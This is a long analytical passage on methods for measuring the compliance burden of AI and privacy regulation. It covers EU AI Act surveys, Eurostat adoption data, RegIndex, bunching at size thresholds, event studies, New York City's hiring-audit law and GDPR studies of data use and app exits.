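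Some figures in the European debate date from late 2022, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. For *AI Act Impact Survey*, Liebl and Klein (2022) surveyed 113 start-ups in six countries. They worked for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI use, and national AI associations contributed. Between 33 and 50 percent of the start-ups' main AI systems counted as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent.

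The start-ups classified their own systems, and about a third had not looked into the Act before the survey. Both percentages could also be right, because the Commission's figure covered all AI systems, including simple ones such as spam filters, while each start-up described its flagship product.

Only 63 of the start-ups estimated their compliance costs, and half of those estimates were between €160,000 and €330,000. That range is close to the Commission study's estimate for setting up a quality management system, so some founders may have repeated a published number. A four-person French company said it couldn't estimate its costs.

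Liebl and Klein's summary says 16 percent of start-ups were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development, but the body of their report gives about 12 percent. The question allowed several answers, so both percentages may refer to the same 18 or so companies, calculated as a share of 113 start-ups in the summary and of 142 answers in the body. The start-ups were only considering these steps, almost two years before the law entered into force.

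One health start-up in the report shows how hard it is to attribute a company's decisions to the right law. It was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients. Certification under the EU's existing medical device rules would cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about 12 months. The company had already dropped another project, which predicted hospitals' demand for blood, because data protection officers could not give it access to the training data. It was considering leaving high-risk AI because of the AI Act, whose cost it could not estimate. If it left, a survey might attribute the whole loss to the AI Act, even though the company could estimate only the cost of the older rules.

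### Interviews about duplicated work

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) had less reason to find a heavy burden, because the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned their study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. However, an association of AI companies supported the study and gave them access to its network. In September and October 2025 they conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants, choosing companies and civil society groups with different views. Such a sample can't show how common a problem is, but the interviews explain how costs arise.

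N26, an online bank, estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with the risk management rules that German banks already follow. The compliance manager at Tiplu, a medical software company, considered human oversight the only really new element. If they are right, companies in these industries would bear most of the cost of meeting the Act's requirements even without the Act.

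Despite the overlap, the cost of complying with the Act isn't negligible for these companies. N26 complained that it would have to document the same work twice, and Tiplu feared separate audits by different inspectors. A company may need little new testing but still have to pay for a second set of documents in a different format. Regulators could remove that cost by accepting the existing documents, without relaxing any safety requirement.

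Several companies described slower work and lost opportunities. A legal technology company had added another round of legal review to its development process. Some companies avoided high-risk uses, even when that limited their business. Customers also hesitated to buy AI products. Empion, which makes hiring software, had seen this hesitation but said it was not losing deals over it. Some companies were postponing compliance until an enforcement authority existed, so a survey of their current costs would understate what the Act will cost them once regulators enforce it.

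### Official statistics on why companies don't use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks companies with at least ten employees why they don't use AI. The 2025 results, which AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* takes from Eurostat's database, look very different depending on the denominator. (The council advises Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.)

| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Share of companies that considered AI but don't use it | Share of all companies surveyed |
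|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | about 6% |
| Concerns about data protection | 52.7% | about 6% |
| AI not useful to the company | 17.8% | about 2% |

Only 11.1 percent of companies had considered AI without adopting it, so "more than half" in the middle column is about 6 percent of all companies in the last. That figure probably overstates the share of companies that AI regulation alone kept from using AI, because companies could give more than one reason, and unclear legal consequences might concern copyright or liability for mistakes rather than the AI Act. The question leaves out companies that use AI but have dropped a product or feature, and companies that ruled AI out so early that they never considered it.

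In 2024, 52.5 percent of the companies that had considered AI cited legal uncertainty, and the share rose by one percentage point in 2025. The AI Act's first duties took effect between the two surveys, but the increase is too small to attribute to them.

Larger companies named unclear legal consequences more often. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives figures of 7.5 percent of all companies with 50 to 249 employees and 8.1 percent of those with 250 or more. Large companies may be more likely to have considered AI, so the difference doesn't mean that legal questions are a bigger concern for them. But it also doesn't support the claim that legal uncertainty mainly deters small companies. That claim may be truer of companies with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat excludes.

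American statistics provide less information about regulation. The Census Bureau has included laws and regulations in its list of possible reasons for not using AI, but its latest results, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), cover how businesses use AI (about 18 percent did), not why others don't. The most recent official figure for the share of businesses naming legal obstacles is therefore the European one. In a smaller survey reported by ICIC, a nonprofit that works with inner-city businesses, almost three-quarters of small-business owners who didn't use AI blamed a lack of knowledge of new digital tools.

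### How the answers go wrong

The Census Bureau invited about 1.2 million businesses to take part in its survey, and around 10 percent responded during the period when it asked detailed questions about AI. Even 117,000 answers can mislead if the businesses that reply differ from those that don't, and a larger sample would not correct this. Suppose a rule burdens 200 of 1,000 companies. If 30 percent of the burdened companies answer a survey about it, but only 10 percent of the others do, the survey receives 60 answers from burdened companies and 80 from the rest. Burdened companies would then make up 43 percent of respondents but only 20 percent of all companies.

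An industry survey is more prone to this problem because companies with a grievance have more reason to answer their trade group. Using a commercial panel, as TechnoMetrica did, reduces that risk, but people who join panels are not a random sample of managers either. Surveys of active companies also miss those that closed or left the market because of a rule, which biases the results toward a lower burden.

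Companies may also exaggerate their compliance costs to influence a legislature. Banks, for example, report higher costs from financial rules than their behavior implies. A company answering a regulator might instead understate its costs, since reporting 500 hours of new safety work would reveal how little it did before.

Consultants also have an interest in high numbers. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, estimates that assessing one AI system separately for each Canadian jurisdiction takes 192 to 256 hours, plus $45,000 to $75,000 for outside experts if a company has none of its own. Etemad's company designed a framework meant to reduce this time and expense. The data came from 15 organizations, ten of them public bodies, and Etemad does not explain how the 15 were chosen. The hours equal exactly 16 a week over the 12 to 16 weeks that an assessment took, so they appear to have been converted from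 weeks rather than recorded. The paper is useful as an example of what a few organizations might face, but not as a basis for a national estimate.

The most common mistake is probably counting work that companies would have done anyway. Empion told Hacker and colleagues that documentation had always been part of good engineering there. If asked what it spends on the documents the AI Act requires, such a company would honestly report the full amount, even though the Act may have added little to that spending.

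### Late products and late models

Almost all the evidence of slowing in these surveys concerns product launches and the adoption of AI by ordinary businesses. The developers in ACT's survey mostly build on other companies' models. Sixty-nine percent used OpenAI's models, only 15 percent used their own, and the median developer expected to spend $46,070 on AI in 2025. Regulation could delay hundreds of such products without delaying the training of frontier models.

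The finding that 60 percent of companies reported late access to AI tools is more relevant to the question, because some of those tools come from the largest developers. But a developer can delay a finished model's release in Europe without having delayed its development. In the interviews, the closest thing to an effect on model development was uncertainty about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Companies didn't know how much they could fine-tune someone else's model before it counted as a new one and they took on the legal duties of a model supplier.

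### A survey that would measure the burden

A better survey would draw a random sample from an official business register, not from a trade group's members or a commercial panel. To estimate a percentage to within five points for small, medium and large companies separately, it would need about 385 answers from each group, or about 1,150 in total. Estimating average costs would take more answers, because a few companies spend far more than the rest. Pursuing 2,000 companies until most of them answered would be better than inviting 12,000 and accepting a 10 percent response rate.

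Participating companies would log staff hours as the work happened, under the duty that required it, such as writing an impact assessment or answering a customer's request for an explanation. They would record outside fees in the same way and mark which costs they expected to pay only once. If two laws required the same document, they would name both, so that researchers wouldn't count its full cost twice. To measure delays, companies would record the planned launch date in advance, then the actual date and the reason for any difference.

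The logs would have to begin before the law did, and include similar companies that it doesn't cover. Suppose covered companies spend 180 hours a year on documentation before a law and 300 hours afterwards, while the others go from 170 to 200. The increase of 30 hours among the others would probably have happened without the law, so its incremental cost is

300 − 180 − 30 = 90 hours

A survey of current documentation alone would report 300. The comparison fails if the law also changes the other companies' behavior, for example because customers demand the same documents from everyone.

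The delay to the EU's high-risk rules leaves a year to collect this baseline, though it would be imperfect because some companies have already begun to prepare. It is nearly too late to collect one for California's rules on automated decisions, which start in January.

Frontier developers are too few to sample, so researchers would have to approach all of them. The hours these companies spend on paperwork would matter less than the dates when a model finished training, the company's own safety tests ended, the documents required by law were ready, and the model was released. If the documents were ready before those tests ended, the paperwork did not delay the release.

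## Inferring burden from what companies do

Economists also infer a rule's burden from share prices and from company decisions, such as hiring a compliance officer or holding back growth, which, unlike survey answers, cost the company money. This evidence can reflect delays and abandoned products that nobody records as compliance costs. But companies hire, grow and invest for many reasons, so every such estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the rule.

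### Wages paid for regulatory work

RegIndex is the share of a company's wage bill that pays for regulatory work. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) built it from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, and a federal survey of jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces. Simkovic and Zhang had earlier tested a similar labor-based measure against RegData.

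The three economists searched 19,636 task descriptions for "regulation," "regulatory" and related terms. They then removed false matches by hand, such as "codes" that meant computer programs, which left 829 tasks. Each task received a value of up to 1, with a lower value if it also served other purposes. Averaging the values of an occupation's tasks, weighted by their importance, gives the share of working time that the occupation spends on regulation. Compliance officers scored highest, at 34.3 percent. A company's score is then

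RegIndex = 100 × Σⱼ sⱼPⱼ / Σⱼ Pⱼ

where Pⱼ is the company's total pay to occupation j and sⱼ is the share of time that occupation spends on regulation. Take a company with a payroll of $10 million and two compliance officers who earn $100,000 each. If nobody else there does regulatory work, the company spends $68,600 on it, for a score of 0.69.

From 2002 to 2014, the average company spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on regulatory work under a narrow definition and 3.33 percent under a broad one that includes tax compliance. The national totals for 2014 range from $79 billion to $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment. All but the lowest total include law and accounting firms. Most of the difference comes from which tasks count as regulatory, so RegIndex is better for comparing companies or years than for estimating what regulation costs.

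RegIndex's key assumption is that people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on regulation wherever they work. A lawyer at a chatbot company gets the same score as a lawyer at a furniture store. Trebbi and colleagues checked this against 14 million job postings and found that mid-sized companies asked for more regulatory skills than small or large ones hiring for the same occupation. So the assumption is not strictly true, and RegIndex probably understates how much the burden varies with company size.

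RegIndex moved in the right direction in the oil and gas test that RegData had failed. Relative to the same comparison industries, it fell sharply for extraction companies after the 2005 energy act and rose quickly after the government tightened offshore rules in 2010. It also rose for credit card issuers after a 2009 consumer protection law, for drug makers after new manufacturing rules in 2008, and for hospitals after the Affordable Care Act.

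These results are encouraging, but the regulatory share of wages can change even when compliance work doesn't. If drilling boomed after 2005, companies would have hired more engineers and crews, and the regulatory share would have fallen even if they kept every compliance officer. A slump in offshore drilling after 2010 would have raised it. Comparing regulatory wages in dollars, as well as shares, would show how much this affects the results.

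RegIndex also complicates the argument that regulation burdens the smallest companies most. It peaks at companies with around 500 employees, where it is 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than at the largest. If fixed costs were the only influence, RegIndex would fall steadily with company size. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise up to 500 employees partly to exemptions for small companies, and they found no evidence that regulators' enforcement efforts explain it.

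However, RegIndex does not count outside lawyers and consultants, who may do nearly all of a ten-person company's compliance work. In industry surveys cited in the paper, outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but those averages may not be representative of start-ups.

### Applying the measure to AI companies

The federal workplace survey is too slow for new AI laws. It reaches each workplace at most once every three years, so Trebbi and colleagues combine three years of answers to calculate a company's score. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the 2028 score would be the first based entirely on answers since then.

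Job postings would provide faster evidence. Researchers could collect frontier developers' postings from before and after SB 53, mark the tasks that carry out a legal duty, such as preparing a transparency report, and multiply the time those tasks take by the advertised salary. Postings would not show when existing staff take on this work, and a company may never fill a job it advertises.

Deciding which work to count is harder. A posting for someone to "test models for biological risks" contains no regulatory keyword, so a search like the one behind RegIndex would miss it even if the company created the job to comply with a law. But counting every safety researcher as compliance staff would overstate the burden, because developers employed safety researchers before any state required safety frameworks. The increase in safety staff since the law took effect is more informative than the total,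 although developers might have hired more anyway as their models became more capable.

The score also depends on how much a company pays its other staff. A developer that spends $2 million of a $1 billion payroll on compliance staff has a score of 0.2 percent. If it then doubles its payroll by hiring researchers, the score falls to 0.1 percent, although the law requires just as much work as before. For companies growing this quickly, analysts should report the dollars spent. Neither figure includes the cost of delaying the release of a finished model while compliance staff complete their report.

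### Companies that stay just below a threshold

Many rules apply only to companies above a certain size. If a rule is costly enough, some companies will stay below the threshold to avoid it. Economists call this bunching, and they use the number of companies that do it to estimate how much the rule costs them.

Suppose a rule costs any company with 50 or more employees $35,000 a year. Without the rule, 100 companies in the country would choose each size. Each additional employee brings in $10,000 of profit a year. A company that would otherwise have 52 employees stops at 49, because the $30,000 it loses by staying smaller is less than the cost of the rule. A company that would otherwise have 53 employees would lose $40,000 by stopping at 49, so it grows and complies.

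| Employees | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies without the rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Companies with the rule | 100 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row can still estimate the rule's cost. The 300 extra companies at 49 employees equal the number missing from 50 to 52. The rule must therefore cost at least $30,000, because otherwise the companies that wanted 52 employees would have hired them, and at most $40,000, because otherwise the companies with 53 would have stayed at 49 too. The estimate includes whatever the owners dislike about the rule, such as lost management time, without requiring a survey.

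The method assumes that company sizes would form a smooth pattern without the rule and that no other rule starts at the same size. It also assumes that companies can control their size but can't easily fake it. If owners can avoid the rule by moving five employees to a second company on paper, many will do so even when complying costs little, and the estimate will be too high. If owners don't know about the threshold, or can't stop growing at exactly 49 employees, the estimate will be too low. Economists have also used bunching to study rules for banks and listed companies.

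### Lost innovation in France

French labor law resembles the example. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007 that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. As in earlier research, they found an unusually large number of companies with just under 50 employees.

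The new finding is that the share of companies with at least one patent rises almost in a straight line with size, drops just before 50 employees, and then rises more slowly. Larger companies could differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so the three economists also tested how companies reacted when demand grew in foreign markets they already exported to. Companies generally patented more, but those just below 50 employees reacted much less, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow.

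Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy by treating the labor rules as a tax on the profits of every company with at least 50 employees. They found that a rate of about 2.6 percent fits the data. In their model, each successful innovation adds a product line, and with their baseline values a company's innovation rises with the square of the profit it expects to gain.

A company well above the threshold keeps 97.4 percent of the profit from a new line, so it innovates about 5 percent less than it would without the rules (0.974² ≈ 0.95). A company about to cross the threshold would have to pay the tax on all of its roughly 14 lines, which costs 14 × 2.6 percent, or about 36 percent of the profit from one line. It therefore keeps only 64 percent of its expected gain and innovates about 60 percent less (0.64² ≈ 0.41).

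Few companies are in that position at any one time. The estimated loss of innovation across the whole economy is 5.7 percent, which lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The economists estimate that the welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2 percent of consumption.

Most of the 5.7 percent comes from companies above the threshold innovating less, so the estimate depends heavily on treating the rules as a tax that grows with profits. If the rules were mainly a fixed cost, they would still discourage a company from hiring its fiftieth employee, but they would barely affect a company with 5,000. Patents rise more slowly with company size above 50 employees, which supports the tax interpretation. Aghion and colleagues did not find the same pattern in Britain or the United States, where no comparable set of labor rules begins at that size.

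The lost patents were also the less important ones. Patents with many later citations or unusually novel text did not decline. The paper's explanation is that a company willing to cross the threshold wants an innovation large enough to help it grow well past 50 employees. If size thresholds in AI laws worked the same way, they might discourage small improvements more than breakthroughs, but labor rules for French companies are weak evidence for that.

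### Why bunching is hard to test for frontier laws

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also have thresholds, at 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. In principle, researchers could look for developers that stop just short of either number. But only a handful of developers train models near this size, compared with the more than 180,000 companies in the French study.

With so few developers, chance alone could produce an apparent cluster. If the number with revenue between $400 million and $500 million normally averaged one, researchers would find two or more about a quarter of the time. Fast growth adds to the problem, because a developer that doubles its revenue every year passes from $400 million to $500 million in about four months and might never report annual revenue in that range.

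The incentive to stay below the revenue threshold is also weak. If the duties cost $2 million a year and the developer earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it would give up at most $10 million in revenue to avoid them. Only a developer whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million would keep it below the threshold. An absence of bunching would therefore show that the duties are not enormously expensive, but not whether they cost $200,000 or $2 million a year.

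The computing threshold is more interesting because it concerns the models themselves. If a developer stopped training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid the law, it might release a weaker model, and the law would have directly affected AI development. But the developer might also have stopped there because it ran out of chips or money. Researchers would need internal planning documents to know which reason applied.

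California's rules on automated decisions are a better candidate. They cover businesses with annual revenue above $26.625 million, the threshold since January 2025, and the state has thousands of companies near that size. But the same threshold applies to the state's whole privacy law, so any bunching would measure the cost of everything the law requires.

### Share prices around an announcement

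An event study uses investors' reactions to estimate what a rule will cost. Researchers first calculate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then compare the actual return on the day of an announcement with the return they would have expected:

A = R − (a + bM)

where R is the company's return that day, M is the market's return, and a and b describe the usual relationship between them. A is called the abnormal return. If the market rises 0.5 percent and a company that normally rises with it falls 0.5 percent, its abnormal return is −1 percent. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $500 million.

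The loss reflects only what investors learned that day. If the announcement raised the chance of a law from 40 to 60 percent, a $500 million loss implies that investors expect the law to cost the company $2.5 billion. The method works only if no other news moved the shares then and researchers know roughly what investors already expected. The second condition is hard to meet for a law that takes years to negotiate.

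*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applies this method to April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies that both had a larger presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience. Company size, foreign business in general and lobbying did not explain it. The paper interprets this to mean that experience with EU rules is an asset when a new rule arrives.

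One group of companies can have a higher return even when the Act is expensive, both overall and for that group. If complying costs an experienced company €10 million and its inexperienced rival €30 million, and the rival's troubles bring the experienced company €15 million in extra profit, the experienced company's shares should rise even though the two companies together pay €40 million. The IMF result is good evidence that investors expected the Act to affect companies differently, but it doesn't measure the total burden.

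The announcement came 19 months before ChatGPT, so the boom that followed ChatGPT's release can't have affected the returns. But the returns also don't reflect the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the EU added during later negotiations.

An event study would have trouble detecting the cost of an American frontier safety law. Suppose such a law costs a $2 trillion technology company $50 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those costs are worth $1 billion today, or 0.05 percent of the company's value. Shares of large technology companies often move more than 1 percent in a day. Most AI start-ups have no publicly traded shares to study.

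### Comparing places with and without AI rules

Most other studies of AI regulation compare states or countries. *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (Nonnecke, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the number of AI laws in each state with how often people there searched Google for ChatGPT and two other AI tools. Nonnecke concluded that state laws do not hinder generative AI adoption and may help drive it.

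This is a weak design. States with many technology workers may search more for ChatGPT and also pass more AI laws, whatever effect the laws have. Searching for a product is also different from using it. ChatGPT is the same product in every state, so a California law that slowed OpenAI down would affect users in Idaho as much as those in California.

A difference-in-differences study removes some of these problems by looking at changes over time. The estimated effect is

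E = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

where C is the average outcome for covered companies, U is the average for companies that the rule doesn't cover, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after it begins. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out. The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount. SB 53 is hard to study this way because it covers nearly every large frontier developer, which leaves no similar group for comparison.

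William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois, examined American state and local AI laws in two papers, which their business school summarized in *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (Gies Business, 2025). In one, they found that the laws reduced companies' risk. Companies responded to the laws by hiring executives to monitor harm from AI and ensure compliance, which reassured investors. In the other, they found that AI laws reduced innovation, largely because the laws were inconsistent and left companies uncertain about what was allowed.

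The two findings may partly describe the same thing, because new products often fail and a company that attempts fewer becomes less risky. Investors might welcome the lower risk while customers lose products they would have wanted. The new executives are also a compliance cost, even if the company gains from employing them. The article gives no effect sizes, and the laws were narrow, since no state had a broad AI law in force at the time. It would be a mistake to apply either result to a safety law like SB 53.

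Evidence from medical devices makes the uncertainty explanation plausible. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, cite a finding that the first company to introduce a new type of device in the United States spends about a third longer in the approval process than later entrants. The delay shrinks when regulators issue clear guidance. AI developers don't need approval under SB 53 or RAISE, so vague terms in those laws would have to slow them down in some other way.

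### Patents before and after EU rules

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics (LSE), compares applications to the European Patent Office before and after three sets of EU rules. It uses the patent categories closest to each set: data security for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), climate technology for the Green Deal, and machine learning and related methods for the AI Act.

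| Rules and starting point | Years compared | EU growth | US growth | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | −24.8 |
| Green Deal, 2019 | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | +17.0 |
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | 2016–20 and 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | +19.3 |

Patents in the EU did not fall after any of the three. The result for privacy patents reversed when Tomić and Dragičević counted only applications from international groups of applicants or inventors, which they treat as higher quality. They conclude that the evidence contradicts the belief that EU regulation suppresses innovation.

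The AI result can't support that conclusion. The whole "after" period is 2021, when the AI Act was only a proposal. The comparison also shows a bigger increase for whichever region was already growing faster. If European AI patents had grown by a steady 28 percent a year since 2016 and American ones by 23 percent, their 2021 totals would be 97.5 and 78.4 percent above the average of the previous five years. Those are almost exactly the published figures, even though neither growth rate changed in 2021 in this example.

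A second method in the paper addresses part of this problem. Tomić and Dragičević combined data from the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland into an artificial comparison region whose earlier AI patenting resembled the EU's. After the proposal, AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU than in the comparison region. Repeating the comparison for countries without such a proposal often produced differences just as large (p = 0.58), so the EU result is indistinguishable from chance.

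Government spending is another complication. The EU paired the AI Act with subsidies for computer chips and research, and regulation and subsidies grew so closely in step that the researchers could not separate their effects. The subsidies could have raised patenting while the prospect of regulation lowered it.

The paper also estimates that regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. It measures regulation with an index of how far product market rules restrict competition, which is different from the burden of AI or privacy law. The EU could score low on that index even if the AI Act were costly.

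### Start-ups and the ChatGPT boom

Data on new companies suggest the opposite of the patent data. Crunchbase, a commercial database, lists more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, AI start-up formation in the EU declined by a statistically significant amount relative to the United States. The GDPR was followed by only a slight, temporary change.

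Founders could have reacted to the April 2021 proposal by choosing another country or another business. But in the same period, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush of investment that favored the United States, which had more existing AI companies, experienced staff and venture capital.

Suppose the number of new AI companies rises from 1,000 to 1,500 a year in the EU and from 2,000 to 4,000 in the United States. That is growth of 50 percent in the EU and 100 percent in the United States, so a difference-in-differences estimate would be that the AI Act reduced growth by 50 percentage points. But if the AI boom would have produced the same growth rates without the Act, the true effect is zero. Checking other regions or adjusting for earlier privacy rules doesn't solve this, because the boom could have increased growth more in the United States than in any other region.

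Ending the data in October 2022 would exclude the ChatGPT boom but leave only 18 months of data after the EU proposed the AI Act. A comparison within the EU would be more convincing. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk but places few requirements on most writing assistants, so if the high-risk duties are burdensome, the number of new hiring-software companies should fall relative to new writing-software companies. Researchers could make the same comparison in the United States to check whether the ChatGPT boom shifted new companies toward writing tools there too.

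Most AI start-ups build on other companies' models, so even a well-measured decline in start-ups wouldn't show that frontier development had slowed. The studies of patents and start-ups also measure different parts of innovation, so both could be right if regulation discouraged new companies while established ones kept patenting.

### New York City's hiring law

All these methods measure how companies respond to a rule, but some companies ignore it. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates in advance. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

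Early compliance appeared to be very low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Assuming a cost of $50,000 per employer, 18 audits would cost $900,000 and audits at all 391 would cost almost $20 million, so an official estimate that assumed full coverage and full compliance would be about 20 times too high.

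The missing reports don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some used no automated tool. Others may have decided that their tool didn't influence decisions enough to count, a judgment the law largely leaves to the employer. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, so the number of posted audits is a poor measure of compliance.

An audit published by New York State's comptroller in December 2025 suggests that weak enforcement was part of the explanation. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's complaint line did not reach the right agency.

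The simple model behind RegIndex shows how much enforcement can matter. A company in the model chooses its compliance staff to minimize the sum of their wages and expected fines, which gives

N = √(pS / w)

where N is the number of compliance staff, p is the chance of an inspection, S is the strictness of the rule, and w is the wage. If the chance of an inspection falls to a hundredth of its former level, the company employs a tenth of the staff, although the text of the law has not changed.

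A study comparing employers in New York City with those in New Jersey would probably find that Local Law 144 costs very little. That would be a fair estimate of the burden so far, but it would understate the burden in a state that copied the law and enforced it. Employers that skip the required audit avoid its cost, but they also provide none of the protection against biased tools that the law was meant to secure.

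## What privacy rules cost companies

New York City barely enforced its hiring law, so employers' behavior there is weak evidence of what a rule costs when companies obey it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies collect, store and use personal information, is a better test. It is one law with broad duties and a known start date, May 25, 2018, and researchers can compare the companies it covers with the many American companies it doesn't.

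The GDPR applies to every company in the EU, whatever its size, and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. A company may have to appoint a data protection officer, assess risky uses of data, keep records of what it does with data, report breaches promptly, and delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

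A tracker would count the GDPR as one law. It might even have recorded a reduction in the number of laws, because the GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each of the 28 member states had written into its own national law, with variations. Handling data still became more expensive, because the new standard, though largely uniform across Europe, was stricter.

The law's incremental cost was also lower for companies that had obeyed the old directive than for those that had ignored it, because they had less to change. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a 2025 paper, describes the law as best understood as an extension and refinement of the directive's requirements. Studies of what companies did after 2018 include some of the cost of catching up with the directive, because they can't separate it from the cost of the new requirements.

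The comparison with uncovered companies is also imperfect. *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026) notes that American companies changed their systems in response to the GDPR even when it didn't bind them. If uncovered companies bear part of the cost, the difference between the groups will understate the cost to covered companies.

### A higher price for data

The best-measured effect of privacy rules is on how much data companies keep. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used billing records from a large cloud computing provider to compare almost 33,000 companies that operated only in the EU or only in the United States, matching them by industry and earlier cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. Relative to American companies, EU companies stored 13 percent less data in the GDPR's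 first year and 26 percent less in its second, when they also did 15 percent less computing. (These figures are differences in logarithms, and the exact second-year declines are about 23 percent for storage and 14 percent for computing.) EU companies may have added data more slowly rather than deleted any.

To turn this into a cost, the economists looked at the ratio of data to computing. In simplified form, their model is

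log(D / C) = k − σ × log((1 + λ)P / Q)

where D is the amount of data, C is the amount of computing, P and Q are their prices, and k reflects the company's technology. λ is the extra cost that the GDPR adds to each unit of data, and σ measures how readily companies replace one input with the other. Earlier price changes at different data centers showed that σ was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so a 10 percent rise in the relative price of data lowers the ratio by 3 or 4 percent. Working backwards from the change in the ratio that prices and technology didn't explain, the economists estimated that the GDPR acted like a 22 percent increase in the cost of data.

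| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Increase in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of production costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Increase in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Cost per year | €4.0 billion | €12.5 billion | €1.6 billion |

The effect shrinks at each step because companies spend much more on computing than on data, and much more on everything else than on either. The total is €18.1 billion a year, or 0.17 percent of the three industries' output. The last steps are rough because they rely on industry surveys for data and computing's share of costs. The plausible range for software is 0.29 to 1.57 percent.

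The cost of data rose by 29 percent for the smallest fifth of companies and by 14 percent for the largest fifth. The increase shrank steadily with company size, whereas the wage-based RegIndex peaks at around 500 employees. This difference may be because many American rules exempt small companies and the GDPR mostly doesn't.

The €18.1 billion covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. It leaves out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and products that companies dropped or never launched. The economists also applied the cost increases to each industry's whole output, including that of multinational companies, although they estimated those increases only from companies operating in one region.

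### The missing apps

The most alarming result about lost products comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The number of available apps fell by about a third within a year, from a peak of 2.8 million. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

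The departures alone did little harm to users, because the apps that left made up only about 3 percent of usage. The apps that never appeared matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40 percent, so the missing apps probably included many that people would have used. This suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed, since otherwise the GDPR would have discouraged mostly weak ones.

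In the economists' model, the value users get from the store is roughly proportional to

N^(1 − s)

where N is the number of apps and s measures how easily one app replaces another, up to 1 for perfect substitutes. They estimated s at 0.36. Cutting N by 47 percent then leaves about 66 percent of the value, close to their published long-run loss of 32 percent. If s were 0.8, the loss would be only 12 percent. The calculation excludes any value users place on privacy without knowing it.

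Whether the GDPR caused the decline is disputed. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. The law covers foreign apps with European users, so it could have driven those out too, but a worldwide cause unrelated to the GDPR would produce the same pattern.

In a reply to the app study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed Google's removal of outdated apps as another cause of the drop in apps. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and then began its first big removal of outdated apps in ten years. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

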